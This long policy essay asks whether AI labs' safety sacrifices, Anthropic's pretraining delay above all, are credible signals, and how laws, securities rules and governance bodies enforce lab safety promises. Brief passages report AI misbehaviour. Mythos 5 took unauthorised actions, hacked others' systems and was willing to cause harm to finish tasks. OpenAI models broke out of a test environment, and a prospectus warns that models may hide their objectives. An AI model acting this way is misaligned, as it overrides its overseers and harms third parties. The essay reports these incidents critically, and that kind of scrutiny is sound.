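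In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is scathing about the offer. He calculates that even if six more generations of models remained before humans lost control, six waits of 14 days would add up to only 84 days. That is three to six times the delay Lifland's group expects, and he still thinks it pitiful. He also faults Amodei for proposing a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days without adopting it alone. His criticism is strong as a judgement of how much safety the wait provides. But the short wait is ambiguous evidence of motive, because a sincere lab that believed it had to stay at the frontier would also hesitate to wait 90 days while its rivals didn't. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, and Anthropic itself decides which models advance the frontier.

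Of the November steps, Anthropic's reassignment of staff may be the largest sacrifice, though it attracted less attention. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Many came from the teams that make models more capable, and people with those skills are scarce. Anthropic can recover some of the loss, because better monitoring and more obedient models are also easier to sell.

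Anthropic had also stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks that summer after two incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. That pause is weaker evidence than the November delay, since almost any company would stop to investigate an embarrassing failure. Amodei said no incident prompted the November delay, and if that is right, Anthropic had less need to act.

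Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9 per cent, on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The offer price of $83 had valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, which implies some 18 billion shares, so its market value grew by roughly $260 billion. The announcement may not have caused the rise. The shares had been volatile since they began trading, and rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption, which investors might have taken as a sign of a powerful model. But anyone who counts the delay as a costly signal has to explain why the company's shareholders gained so much that day. One possibility is that they expected the delay to be short and thought the reputation was worth having.

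### Two lists of nine

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out two lists that assess Anthropic's record. On 19 October 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised the company's response to the leak of its draft bill and listed nine things that made him doubt its priorities. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered two days later with his own list of nine decisions from the past year that he said had helped safety at considerable commercial cost.

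| Amodei's item | Kind of act | What Anthropic gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Support for SB 53 and other state laws | Advocacy | Political goodwill |
| Strict biology safeguards | Restraint | Some scientific customers |
| Delay of Mythos | Restraint | Part of its lead and some revenue |
| The essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Advocacy | Political goodwill |
| Dispute with the Pentagon | Restraint | Defence business |
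| Support for export controls | Limit on others | Perhaps the goodwill of chip suppliers |
| No sales to companies controlled from China | Restraint that also limits others | Some revenue |
| Detailed risk reports and system cards | Disclosure | Staff time and some embarrassment |
| 5 per cent stock contribution to a public benefit fund | Gift | Very large, if it means 5 per cent of the company |

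Only four of the nine involve giving up business or speed. The refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies is the least clear example. When Anthropic adopted the policy in 2025, an executive told the *Financial Times* that it would reduce revenue by hundreds of millions of dollars, a large amount for the company then. But the policy also kept Claude away from potential competitors and pleased officials in Washington, so a lab had commercial reasons to consider it.

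The advocacy did carry risks. Amodei says that supporting SB 53 was politically dangerous at the time and that Anthropic had argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed. If so, Anthropic asked for tighter limits on itself than the law imposed. Export controls are different because their burden falls on others, however unpopular Anthropic's position may have been.

The stock contribution is probably the largest in dollar terms, since five per cent of a company worth $1.5 trillion is $75 billion. A purely commercial company would need an extraordinary gain in reputation to justify giving that much, so the gift is decent evidence that the people in charge care about more than profit. But it does little to show that they would slow down, because intending to give money away gives them another reason to earn it.

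Calvin's items fall into four groups.

| Calvin's items | Kind of act | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A team designing its own chips, $500 billion in computing deals, Claude "leading" 26 per cent of AI development tasks, and heavy spending of computing power on faster AI research | Investment in speed | Ordinary business that predates his call to pace the frontier |
| Version 3 of the scaling policy, and a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules for internal use of models | Loosening its own limits | Needed for flexibility |
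| A letter to Congress playing down hacking by Claude, and the remark "you can't do safety from second place" | Statements | Could have been handled better |
| The leaked draft bill | Private request for rules | Could have been handled better |

Amodei's answer about timing doesn't work well because his own list includes SB 53, Mythos and the Pentagon dispute, which also predate his September essay. If the company can take credit for what it did before the essay, critics can also fault it for its actions in that period.

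His better answer to the first group is that Anthropic's strategy has always required it to be at the frontier. Both a sincere lab with that strategy and a purely commercial one would buy chips and computing power, so the purchases are weak evidence of which kind of lab Anthropic is, though they reveal a lot about what it does. A company can delay one training run by six weeks and still speed up the field as a whole.

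The letter to Congress matters more than an ordinary mistake. Anthropic told lawmakers that the incidents in which Claude had hacked other people's systems were best explained by a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, and later retracted that claim. Its own investigation described "motivated reasoning" in Mythos 5, which had continued to treat its environment as a simulation despite evidence that it wasn't, and had been willing to take harmful actions to finish its task (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). A lab that wanted to avoid regulation would have had good reason to send the original account. The retraction is mildly reassuring, though leaving a false statement to Congress uncorrected would have been risky.

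Amodei argued that a company acting quickly will make some mistakes and that the right number isn't zero. That is true, but honest mistakes should sometimes help the company and sometimes hurt it, and the letter, the remark and the draft bill all favoured Anthropic. Calvin naturally chose examples that did, so they may not be representative. The overstrict biology filter may be a mistake that hurt Anthropic.

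Amodei concluded that his list far outweighs Calvin's. Nobody can check that, because the lists have no common unit. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's items required substantial sacrifices and doesn't believe any of them was a nefarious scheme, but he thinks Anthropic was forced into several of them, including in ways the public couldn't see. If he is right, those items are weaker evidence of the company's character than Amodei supposes. The same should apply to Calvin's list, since competition may have forced some of those decisions too.

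### What have the other labs given up?

OpenAI's strongest example of giving something up is its August 2026 slowdown, when it lost some time to its closest rivals. But the two-week training pause followed a break-in by several of its own models, and its scaling policy called for the action on Astra. Like Anthropic's summer pause, the slowdown shows that the company will stop when something has gone badly wrong. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

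OpenAI has also restrained itself in smaller ways. In 2024 it demonstrated Voice Engine, which could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. It was a promising product that OpenAI could have sold, but the company kept it from general release because of the risk of fraud. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model whose weights it planned to publish, saying it needed more safety tests, and released it a few weeks later. That delay was short, but it came when extra care was most useful, because publishing weights is irreversible.

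OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in 2026 at the government's request, so the restriction was compliance, like Anthropic's shutdown in June, and doesn't belong on this list. In a report that month, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules. This belief gives a lab a principled reason not to make large sacrifices by itself, but it is also convenient for a company that doesn't want to make them.

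Google held back a chatbot before Anthropic did. It demonstrated LaMDA in 2021 but offered the public nothing comparable until 2023, after ChatGPT had forced it to respond. Executives spoke of the damage a chatbot's errors could do to Google's reputation, and the company also had a highly profitable search business to protect. The delay was very expensive, but it is weak evidence of concern for the public, because caution and commercial interest both favored waiting.

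The closest parallel to Anthropic's Pentagon dispute is also at Google. In 2018, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of employees protested. It then dropped out of the bidding for a defence cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because the work might conflict with its new AI principles. It also lacked some of the required certifications, so it might not have won. In 2025 it removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons, which suggests that its refusal in 2018 was not proof of a lasting principle.

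A delayed release is not always a sign of restraint. In October 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon weeks before people could use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, attributed the delay to bad marketing, and without a stated safety rationale there is no reason to count it as restraint.

There is less to report at Meta and xAI. In 2023, Meta declined to release Voicebox, a speech generator, because of the potential for misuse. This was a real departure for a company that usually published its models, but Voicebox was a research project, not a flagship product. Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and founded xAI the same month. The letter was advocacy, and xAI didn't pause. There is no well-known case of xAI holding back a leading model to its own disadvantage.

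This comparison favours Anthropic partly because Anthropic talks about its sacrifices more than the other labs do. A lab that quietly cancels a dangerous project gets no credit. Altman has said that OpenAI sometimes decides not to train a model, but nobody can weigh such decisions without details. Still, outsiders can easily see when a major product goes on general release, and Anthropic's four-month delay with Mythos is the longest recent delay for safety reasons by any of these companies.

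### Is restraint just good marketing?

Saying that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises how capable it is. Critics have suspected labs of using safety warnings as marketing since GPT-2, and the timing of events in 2026 has strengthened that suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic called in June for the world to have the option of slowing down or pausing AI, days after it had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares. Karpf (2026) remarks in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very concerned about the race, but not enough to delay the share sale. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has gone further, saying that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. Nolan observed in September that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety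 without slowing so much that they lost customers.

The usual reply is that people can invent a hidden motive for anything. Amodei made a version of this argument in October, when he pointed out that people could suggest ulterior motives for each of his nine decisions. He is right that a theory explains nothing if it fits every possible act, as when critics attribute releasing a model to greed and withholding it to advertising.

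But the marketing theory does make predictions. A lab that restrains itself for publicity should announce it early and loudly, choose sacrifices that make its products look powerful, avoid annoying existing customers, and stop once the headlines fade. GPT-2 fits fairly well, except that OpenAI kept to its staged release for nine months. The Mythos delay fits partly, because the announcement advertised the model's abilities. However, Anthropic had held the model for about two months before it published the system card, and kept withholding it for about two months after the headlines. The biology filters hardly fit, because they make Claude look worse to its users.

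The evidence from November for the theory is mixed. Anthropic had already paused some releases and limited internal use of a frontier model before Amodei told the public, so at least some of its restraint began privately. It also announced the pretraining delay eleven days after the share sale, too late to attract buyers for the offering. But founders and staff still owned many shares, and the price rose.

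The complaint about hidden motives also applies to claims of hidden virtue. Amodei told Calvin that much of what Calvin criticised follows from the race to the top, the strategy of leading the industry in order to improve it. By that reasoning, buying half a trillion dollars' worth of computing power and dropping the promise to pause are both consistent with concern about safety. If holding back shows that Anthropic cares and pressing ahead shows that it is following its strategy, no decision could count against it. The strategy is useful as evidence only if it rules something out. Amodei denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, which is a start, but it would be more useful to know how much risk would make Anthropic give up its place at the frontier.

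The strategy also makes restraint weaker evidence of a lab's intentions. Amodei wants "market-like forces" to spread responsible practices, and the better this works, the more labs will adopt those practices whatever their intentions. He might reasonably answer that he cares more about rivals being careful than about getting credit for sincerity.

The decision due in January will be a better test than the announcement. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the pretraining delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. By then the favourable coverage will have faded, the delay will have cost more, and competitors may have caught up. But his announcement set no measurable standard for that progress, so if pretraining starts on time, outsiders will have trouble telling whether Anthropic finished the work or was just unwilling to wait longer.

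## What does it cost a lab to break or rewrite a promise?

If Anthropic started its delayed training run in January with the safety work half done, it would mainly lose the trust of people who had believed the announcement. Fearon called such losses audience costs. His theory of tying hands depends on them, since a promise does little to constrain a lab that would lose nothing by breaking it.

### What happens to leaders who go back on their word

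The best-known evidence that audience costs exist comes from surveys about war. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, had American adults read about a country that invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, he threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both, so the versions differed only in the empty threat, which raised disapproval of the president by about 16 percentage points. The increase was larger if he had escalated further before backing down, and it was especially clear among politically active people.

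That drop doesn't show that such threats are credible, because a president can also lose support by going to war. He has reason to carry out a threat only if backing down would be worse. Trager and Vavreck point out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz didn't make this comparison, and they measure approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. A lab may likewise gain more from breaking a promise than it loses in goodwill.

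A lab that promises restraint is more like a president who promises to stay out of a war than one who threatens to enter it. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* finds that the public punishes a president who promises to stay out and then sends troops, but less severely than one who makes an empty threat. In *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016), Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger find that part of the penalty for an empty threat is for making the threat at all, because some voters dislike belligerence. Tomz's 16 points therefore probably overstate how much the public punished the president for breaking his word.

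### Do companies pay for broken promises?

Nobody appears to have run Tomz's experiment on a lab's safety policy. The nearest equivalent is a marketing study, *Corporate Hypocrisy* (2009), in which Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz told people about a company whose conduct contradicted its stated standards. People thought the company more hypocritical if it had announced the standards before the bad news rather than after. More abstract wording could reduce the damage, which gives companies a reason to be vague. But the study measured opinions, and people who disapprove of a company often keep buying from it.

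Share prices are better evidence of real losses. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin studied 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million. The companies' losses from damaged reputations, through lower sales and higher costs, were more than 7.5 times as large as all the legal penalties combined.

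*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), by Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly, reported a very different result for pollution. Companies lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, with little sign of a further loss from damaged reputation. This is likely because a company that falsifies its accounts cheats investors and lenders it will need again, while pollution mostly harms people who don't do business with the company.

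Promises about catastrophic risk mainly protect people who have no dealings with the lab, so legal penalties probably matter more for these promises than for most of what a lab tells its customers.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent and Google's late document

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over four years. Ten months later the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* then reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

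The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, 20 per cent of the 2023 amount would be about 0.25 per cent of the total after four years (20/81). OpenAI also didn't publish the total or say when the team would receive its share, so it could argue that most of the computing power was due later. After American senators asked about the promise in 2024, Altman said OpenAI would give at least 20 per cent to safety work "across the entire company". This new promise is easier to keep because many more activities count towards it.

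OpenAI lost two leading researchers, Sutskever and Leike, and Leike joined Anthropic. But Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier, so he had other reasons to leave. In the same week as the resignations, journalists revealed that OpenAI had been making departing staff sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company, so it is impossible to tell how much of the bad publicity came from the broken promise. Investors didn't seem put off. That October, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, nearly twice its value at the start of the year.

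In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limitations. Google said the release was experimental and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available, although within days anyone could use the model free of charge. It published a short model card three weeks after the release and a fuller report later in April.

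In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them. It paid no fine, and there is no sign that it lost many users. The complaints may still have had some effect, because Google launched Gemini 3 Pro that November together with a model card and a safety report. Publishing on time is a small burden for Google, so even mild embarrassment might be enough to make it keep this sort of promise. Embarrassment would be much less likely to make a company give up a product.

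### What did Anthropic's rewrite cost it?

Anthropic relied more on its reputation for safety than OpenAI or Google did, so it had more to lose when it dropped most of its duty to pause in February 2026. Yet its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter and reached about $17 billion in the third. Any customers who left because of the rewrite were too few to stop that growth.

The rewrite might still have cost Anthropic some sales. New models were driving demand, and in the same month President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after it refused the Pentagon's terms. That dispute drove some customers away and may have attracted others who admired the refusal. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz attributes this to problems with the models, concerns about how long Anthropic keeps users' data, and competition from OpenAI's Astra, and doesn't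 mention the broken promise. Isolating the effect of the broken promise would require comparing Anthropic with a similar lab that kept its promise during the same months, and no such lab exists.

The effect on recruitment is just as hard to measure. Anthropic can clearly still hire, since it now has more than 5,000 employees, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Former employees told Nolan that the company had sometimes struggled to preserve its concern for safety as it grew. Breaking or rewriting promises may have deterred some careful researchers, but people who decide not to apply leave no public trace.

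Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September over safety. Until then, Anthropic had largely avoided the public criticism that departing researchers had directed at OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). According to Fortune, Coxon complained that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". Because he objected to the race, he might have left even if Anthropic had kept its old promise to pause.

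Anthropic has most clearly lost support among its allies in AI safety. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to "get everyone killed". On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters to call for a ban on AI systems that autonomously build more powerful AI.

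A day earlier, the Center for AI Safety and dozens of prominent people had signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI the company itself warns about, and of using "safety branding" to court investors, staff and the public. It also says the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

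The word "quietly" is unfair to the February rewrite, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. It more fairly describes how the company disclosed in November that it had met its automated-research threshold. The signatories also had different reasons for objecting. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants AI development to stop, while Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, campaigns for it to go faster. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor. Some of these people were never Anthropic's allies, so the company lost less support than the number of signatories suggests.

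The statement appeared nine months after the rewrite but only a month after the draft bill leaked, and its objections cover the race and the lobbying as well as the weaker pledges. The rewrite probably contributed to the break, but nobody can say how much. Losing these allies does little immediate harm to sales, but it matters if they stop defending Anthropic to lawmakers or recommending it to graduates.

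The share sale went ahead the next day. Nolan puts the company's value at the end of the first day at about $1.76 trillion, compared with about $1.5 trillion at the offer price. This doesn't prove that the rewrite cost shareholders nothing. If distrust had lowered the company's value by 1 per cent, they would have lost $15 billion, far more than any likely fine. But Anthropic's shares moved by almost 16 per cent on 30 November alone, so a 1 per cent loss would be impossible to detect. Buyers had also known about the rewrite for nine months, and some may have preferred the company without a duty to pause.

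### California's law and its first test

None of these audiences had the power to rule that a promise had been broken. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives that job to a court. It works in four steps:

1. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that trains a model above a set computing threshold must publish a safety framework. The framework has to explain, among other things, how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks.
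2. The developer must follow its framework.
3. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following the framework, though the law excuses a statement made reasonably and in good faith.
4. If it breaks these rules, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 regulates which topics a framework must cover more than how strict it must be. A lab can set high thresholds, choose weak safeguards and still comply. It can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A lab can therefore avoid the penalty for breaking a promise by rewriting the promise first.

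The first known accusation came within six weeks, when the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex had broken both the law and OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Its disputed reading of the framework exempted models that couldn't work alone for long periods. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had put this model in that group, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure that ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

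California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny that he was investigating OpenAI. In the ten months since, he doesn't appear to have announced a lawsuit or a finding, so the allegation remains unresolved. He could still be investigating confidentially.

OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by changing one sentence of its framework before the release. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires little more than that a company choose its own plan, be honest about it and follow it. The law currently catches mostly labs that are careless about paperwork. It is still of some use, because a lab that has to publish a weaker rule before a launch draws attention to the change, whereas a generous reading of an old rule may go unnoticed.

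New York's RAISE Act, in the version Governor Hochul agreed to, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives labs 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California, and creates an office to oversee them. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

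### What the European code adds

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with a binding law, the AI Act. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses must still obey the Act and show in another way that it complies.

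The code goes further than SB 53 on content. Signatories must define risk levels in advance, decide which are acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. They must send the EU's AI Office the full framework, including passages they withhold from the public. They must also send any update within five working days of adopting it, so an official can ask why a safeguard was removed.

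The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and require a company to reduce a risk or take the model off the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawal is probably the more serious threat, because the company would lose sales until it fixed the problem. But companies write much of the detail themselves, and officials have to decide whether they agree with a company's interpretation of "acceptable". It is too early to know how strict they will be.

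### Promises to customers and investors

A lab can also face legal action under older laws against misleading people. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. State attorneys general enforce similar laws. Florida sued OpenAI for deceptive practices in June 2026 (Faegre Drinker, 2026). In August, fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, complaining in their letter that the company had never confirmed that its isolated test environment was in fact isolated (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026).

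These laws don't fit a promise to pause well. Someone who pays for Claude to write software may not have chosen it because of the scaling policy. A promise about the future is also usually deceptive only if the company didn't intend to keep it when it made it, so Anthropic could argue that it intended to keep the promise in 2023 and changed its mind in 2026. That defense would be much weaker if Anthropic had kept advertising the pause after dropping it.

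Penalties under consumer law become harsher once a company is under an order. In 2012 Facebook settled a case about broken privacy promises by accepting an order not to mislead users again. The Federal Trade Commission found that Facebook had violated the order and in 2019 fined it $5 billion, about 9 per cent of the previous year's revenue, but its shares rose on news of the fine. If a lab accepted a similar order on safety, its next broken promise could be very expensive.

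Since November, Anthropic has also had to answer to public shareholders. Under American securities law, buyers in a public offering can sue if the prospectus contained a material falsehood or a misleading omission. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They can recover the amount by which the shares have fallen below the offer price, minus any part of the fall that the company shows had other causes. Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83. If a false statement about safety caused the price to fall 10 per cent below that, the loss on those shares would be about $8 billion.

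Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) makes few promises that could lead to such a case. Its cover describes the corporate structure as "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety. The filing says the company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. That duty doesn't require any particular safeguard.

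The warnings are far more specific. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that Anthropic's ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline" as the models get better at hiding their objectives. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section is about 69,800 words long, more than four times the length of Meta's. These warnings inform the public, but they also protect Anthropic, because investors can't easily claim that the company hid a danger it disclosed.

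Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. He reads it as saying the company won't slow down unless the whole industry does. Five weeks after filing it, Anthropic delayed a training run on its own. The company did more than it had told investors to expect, which is legally safer than doing less.

Securities law has probably made Anthropic more candid. The company disclosed that it had met its automated-research threshold in an amendment to its prospectus, where omitting something so important could have led to lawsuits. But the law protects investors' money, not the public's safety. If Anthropic broke a promise in order to release a model early and its shares rose, shareholders would have no loss to sue over.

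Investors would have a case if the broken promise ended in disaster. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, American regulators found that Boeing had misled investors about the plane's safety. The company paid $200 million to settle the case in 2022. The penalty came years later, and Boeing would have been much more careful if it had expected the crashes.

### Can the Long-Term Benefit Trust enforce a promise?

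The blog post *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* considers five things that might make Anthropic hold back its next training run: its own scaling policy, its customers, the companies that finance its computing power, its public shareholders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It treats only the Trust as a serious possibility.

The Trust's main power is to choose four of the seven directors. The founders choose the other three. If the chief executive released a model without an external review that the scaling policy required, the Trust would first have to find out. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for staff to report policy violations, but a report reaches the trustees only if somebody passes it on. Once the Trust knew, it could remove directors it had elected and appoint others who promised to enforce the policy. The new majority could order the chief executive to comply, or dismiss him.

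The board can resist the Trust's changes to one of the Trust's four seats, according to an October 2026 TechCrunch report relayed by ifeng. If the Trust fills that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the change and put it to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Without that seat, the Trust has three directors, the same number as the founders, so in a serious conflict the employees could decide who controls the board.

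Employees might support the Trust, since many joined Anthropic because of its safety work. But they also own shares that could lose value if the company stopped. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he did. Anthropic's trustees would have to expect a similar reaction if they removed a popular chief executive.

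Outsiders also know little about the Trust's rules. Before the share sale, loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust agreement wasn't public, and assumed that it let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust. The trustees' backgrounds are in global health, central banking, national security and physics. Mowshowitz regards the Trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The Trust existed when Anthropic dropped the promise to pause, and there is no public sign that it objected.

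Anthropic's legal form gives shareholders another possible remedy. The company is a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law allows to pursue a public purpose as well as profit. This protects directors from being sued by investors for putting safety first. Shareholders can also sue if directors fail to balance the company's interests, but in a listed company they must own 2 per cent of the shares or at least $2 million worth. At the 30 November share price, $2 million would buy about 19,000 shares. This legal form does little to require restraint, because almost any informed decision by directors without a conflict of interest would satisfy the court, and the public can't sue at all.

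OpenAI has made governance promises to public officials. The Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025) reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, approved the company's restructuring in October 2025 and said he had won concessions. Under the terms, directors must consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security questions, and a safety committee can halt a release. Bonta or his successors could object if OpenAI broke these terms, which is an advantage over the Trust, which depends on support from people inside Anthropic. However, no one can complain that OpenAI ignored its committee unless the committee first decides that a model is too dangerous.

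### How large would a penalty have to be?

A company that cares only about money will keep a promise if

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > gain from breaking the promise.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. The table compares the maximum penalties with that daily figure.

| Device | Who can use it | Maximum penalty | Equivalent in Anthropic's revenue |
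|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation | Under 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | New York State | $3 million for a repeated violation | Under 24 minutes |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3 per cent of the previous year's revenue, and withdrawal of the model | About 11 days of that year's revenue, plus lost sales |
| Securities law | People who bought shares in the offering | Their losses below the offer price | About 44 days if the price falls 10 per cent below it |
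| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees, possibly with employees | Removal of directors, who can dismiss the chief executive | No fixed amount |

Suppose a new model would add 5 per cent to Anthropic's revenue, and the company could release it 30 days early by breaking a promise. The company would gain about $280 million. If it thought it had an even chance of escaping punishment, the penalty would have to exceed $560 million to deter it. California could impose that much only if a court counted more than 500 violations, and SB 53 doesn't say how to count them. The European maximum would be large enough. Anthropic's revenue was about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so a fine in 2027 could exceed $1 billion.

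The example leaves out the value of a month's lead over competitors, which could be more than the revenue. It also leaves out other consequences that could come with a small fine. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, and a court's finding would settle arguments like the one over Codex, where each side read the rules differently. Customers and recruits who ignored a watchdog's accusation might take a judgment more seriously. A $1 million fine could therefore do some good even though the money is trivial.

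No fine or lawsuit can cover the harm from the worst outcomes. Nolan quotes a warning in the prospectus that the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. If the harm exceeds what a company owns, the company can't pay for all of it, so the threat of having to pay deters it too little. This is the main reason to enforce a safety promise before anyone gets hurt.

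### Why an enforceable promise may be a smaller one

A larger penalty for breaking promises can discourage labs from making them. In a hypothetical example, a strong safety promise is worth $10 million to a lab in reputation. One lab thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will have to break the promise, and another thinks the chance is 50 per cent. The first lab will make the promise if it expects the penalty for breaking it to be less than $100 million, and the second if it expects the penalty to be less than $20 million.

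| Expected penalty for a breach | Who makes the promise |
|---|---|
| Below $20 million | Both labs |
| Between $20 million and $100 million | Only the lab that expects to keep it |
| Above $100 million | Neither |

When the penalty is in the middle range, only the more reliable lab finds the promise worth making, which is what Spence's theory requires of a good signal. Above that range, even a fairly reliable lab doesn't make the promise, and the public loses a commitment that the lab would probably have kept.

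Labs can also respond by making a smaller promise. In an article published by the Midas Project, Gallagher writes that Anthropic did this just before SB 53 took effect, when it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law instead of submitting its scaling policy. The new document defines levels of risk but, by her account, attaches no binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises stayed in the scaling policy, which the law did not cover, so SB 53 did not stop Anthropic from dropping the pause eight weeks later. OpenAI now also has a separate document for legal compliance.

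Surprisingly, Anthropic went to this trouble over a fine it could earn back in minutes. Its lawyers may have worried more about disclosure in court and bad publicity, or they may have followed the usual advice not to promise a regulator more than the law requires. Either way, a penalty far too small to deter a profitable breach was apparently enough to make the enforceable promise weaker.

Two policy researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted in July 2024 that scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power wouldn't tolerate promises that reduced their returns. Making the promises enforceable doesn't remove the pressure from these groups, and labs that can choose their own terms will choose easier ones in response.

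Lawmakers could prevent this by setting a minimum that every lab's framework must meet. A law can require a lab to state the level of danger at which it would hold back a model, and to let an outsider check whether it does so, without specifying how to build the safeguard. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed standards may be a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to specify the right safeguards. He has a point about technical detail, but these requirements don't depend on it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have also proposed an arrangement in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them.

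A law could also slow rewriting. If a lab had to give 90 days' notice before weakening its framework, it couldn't change an inconvenient rule in the week of a launch, and staff, customers and officials would have time to object. A lab that had found a mistake in its rules would also have to wait, unless the law let a regulator approve an urgent change. The notice period would work only if it covered all of a lab's safety policy, because otherwise the lab could keep its firmest promises in a document the law didn't cover.
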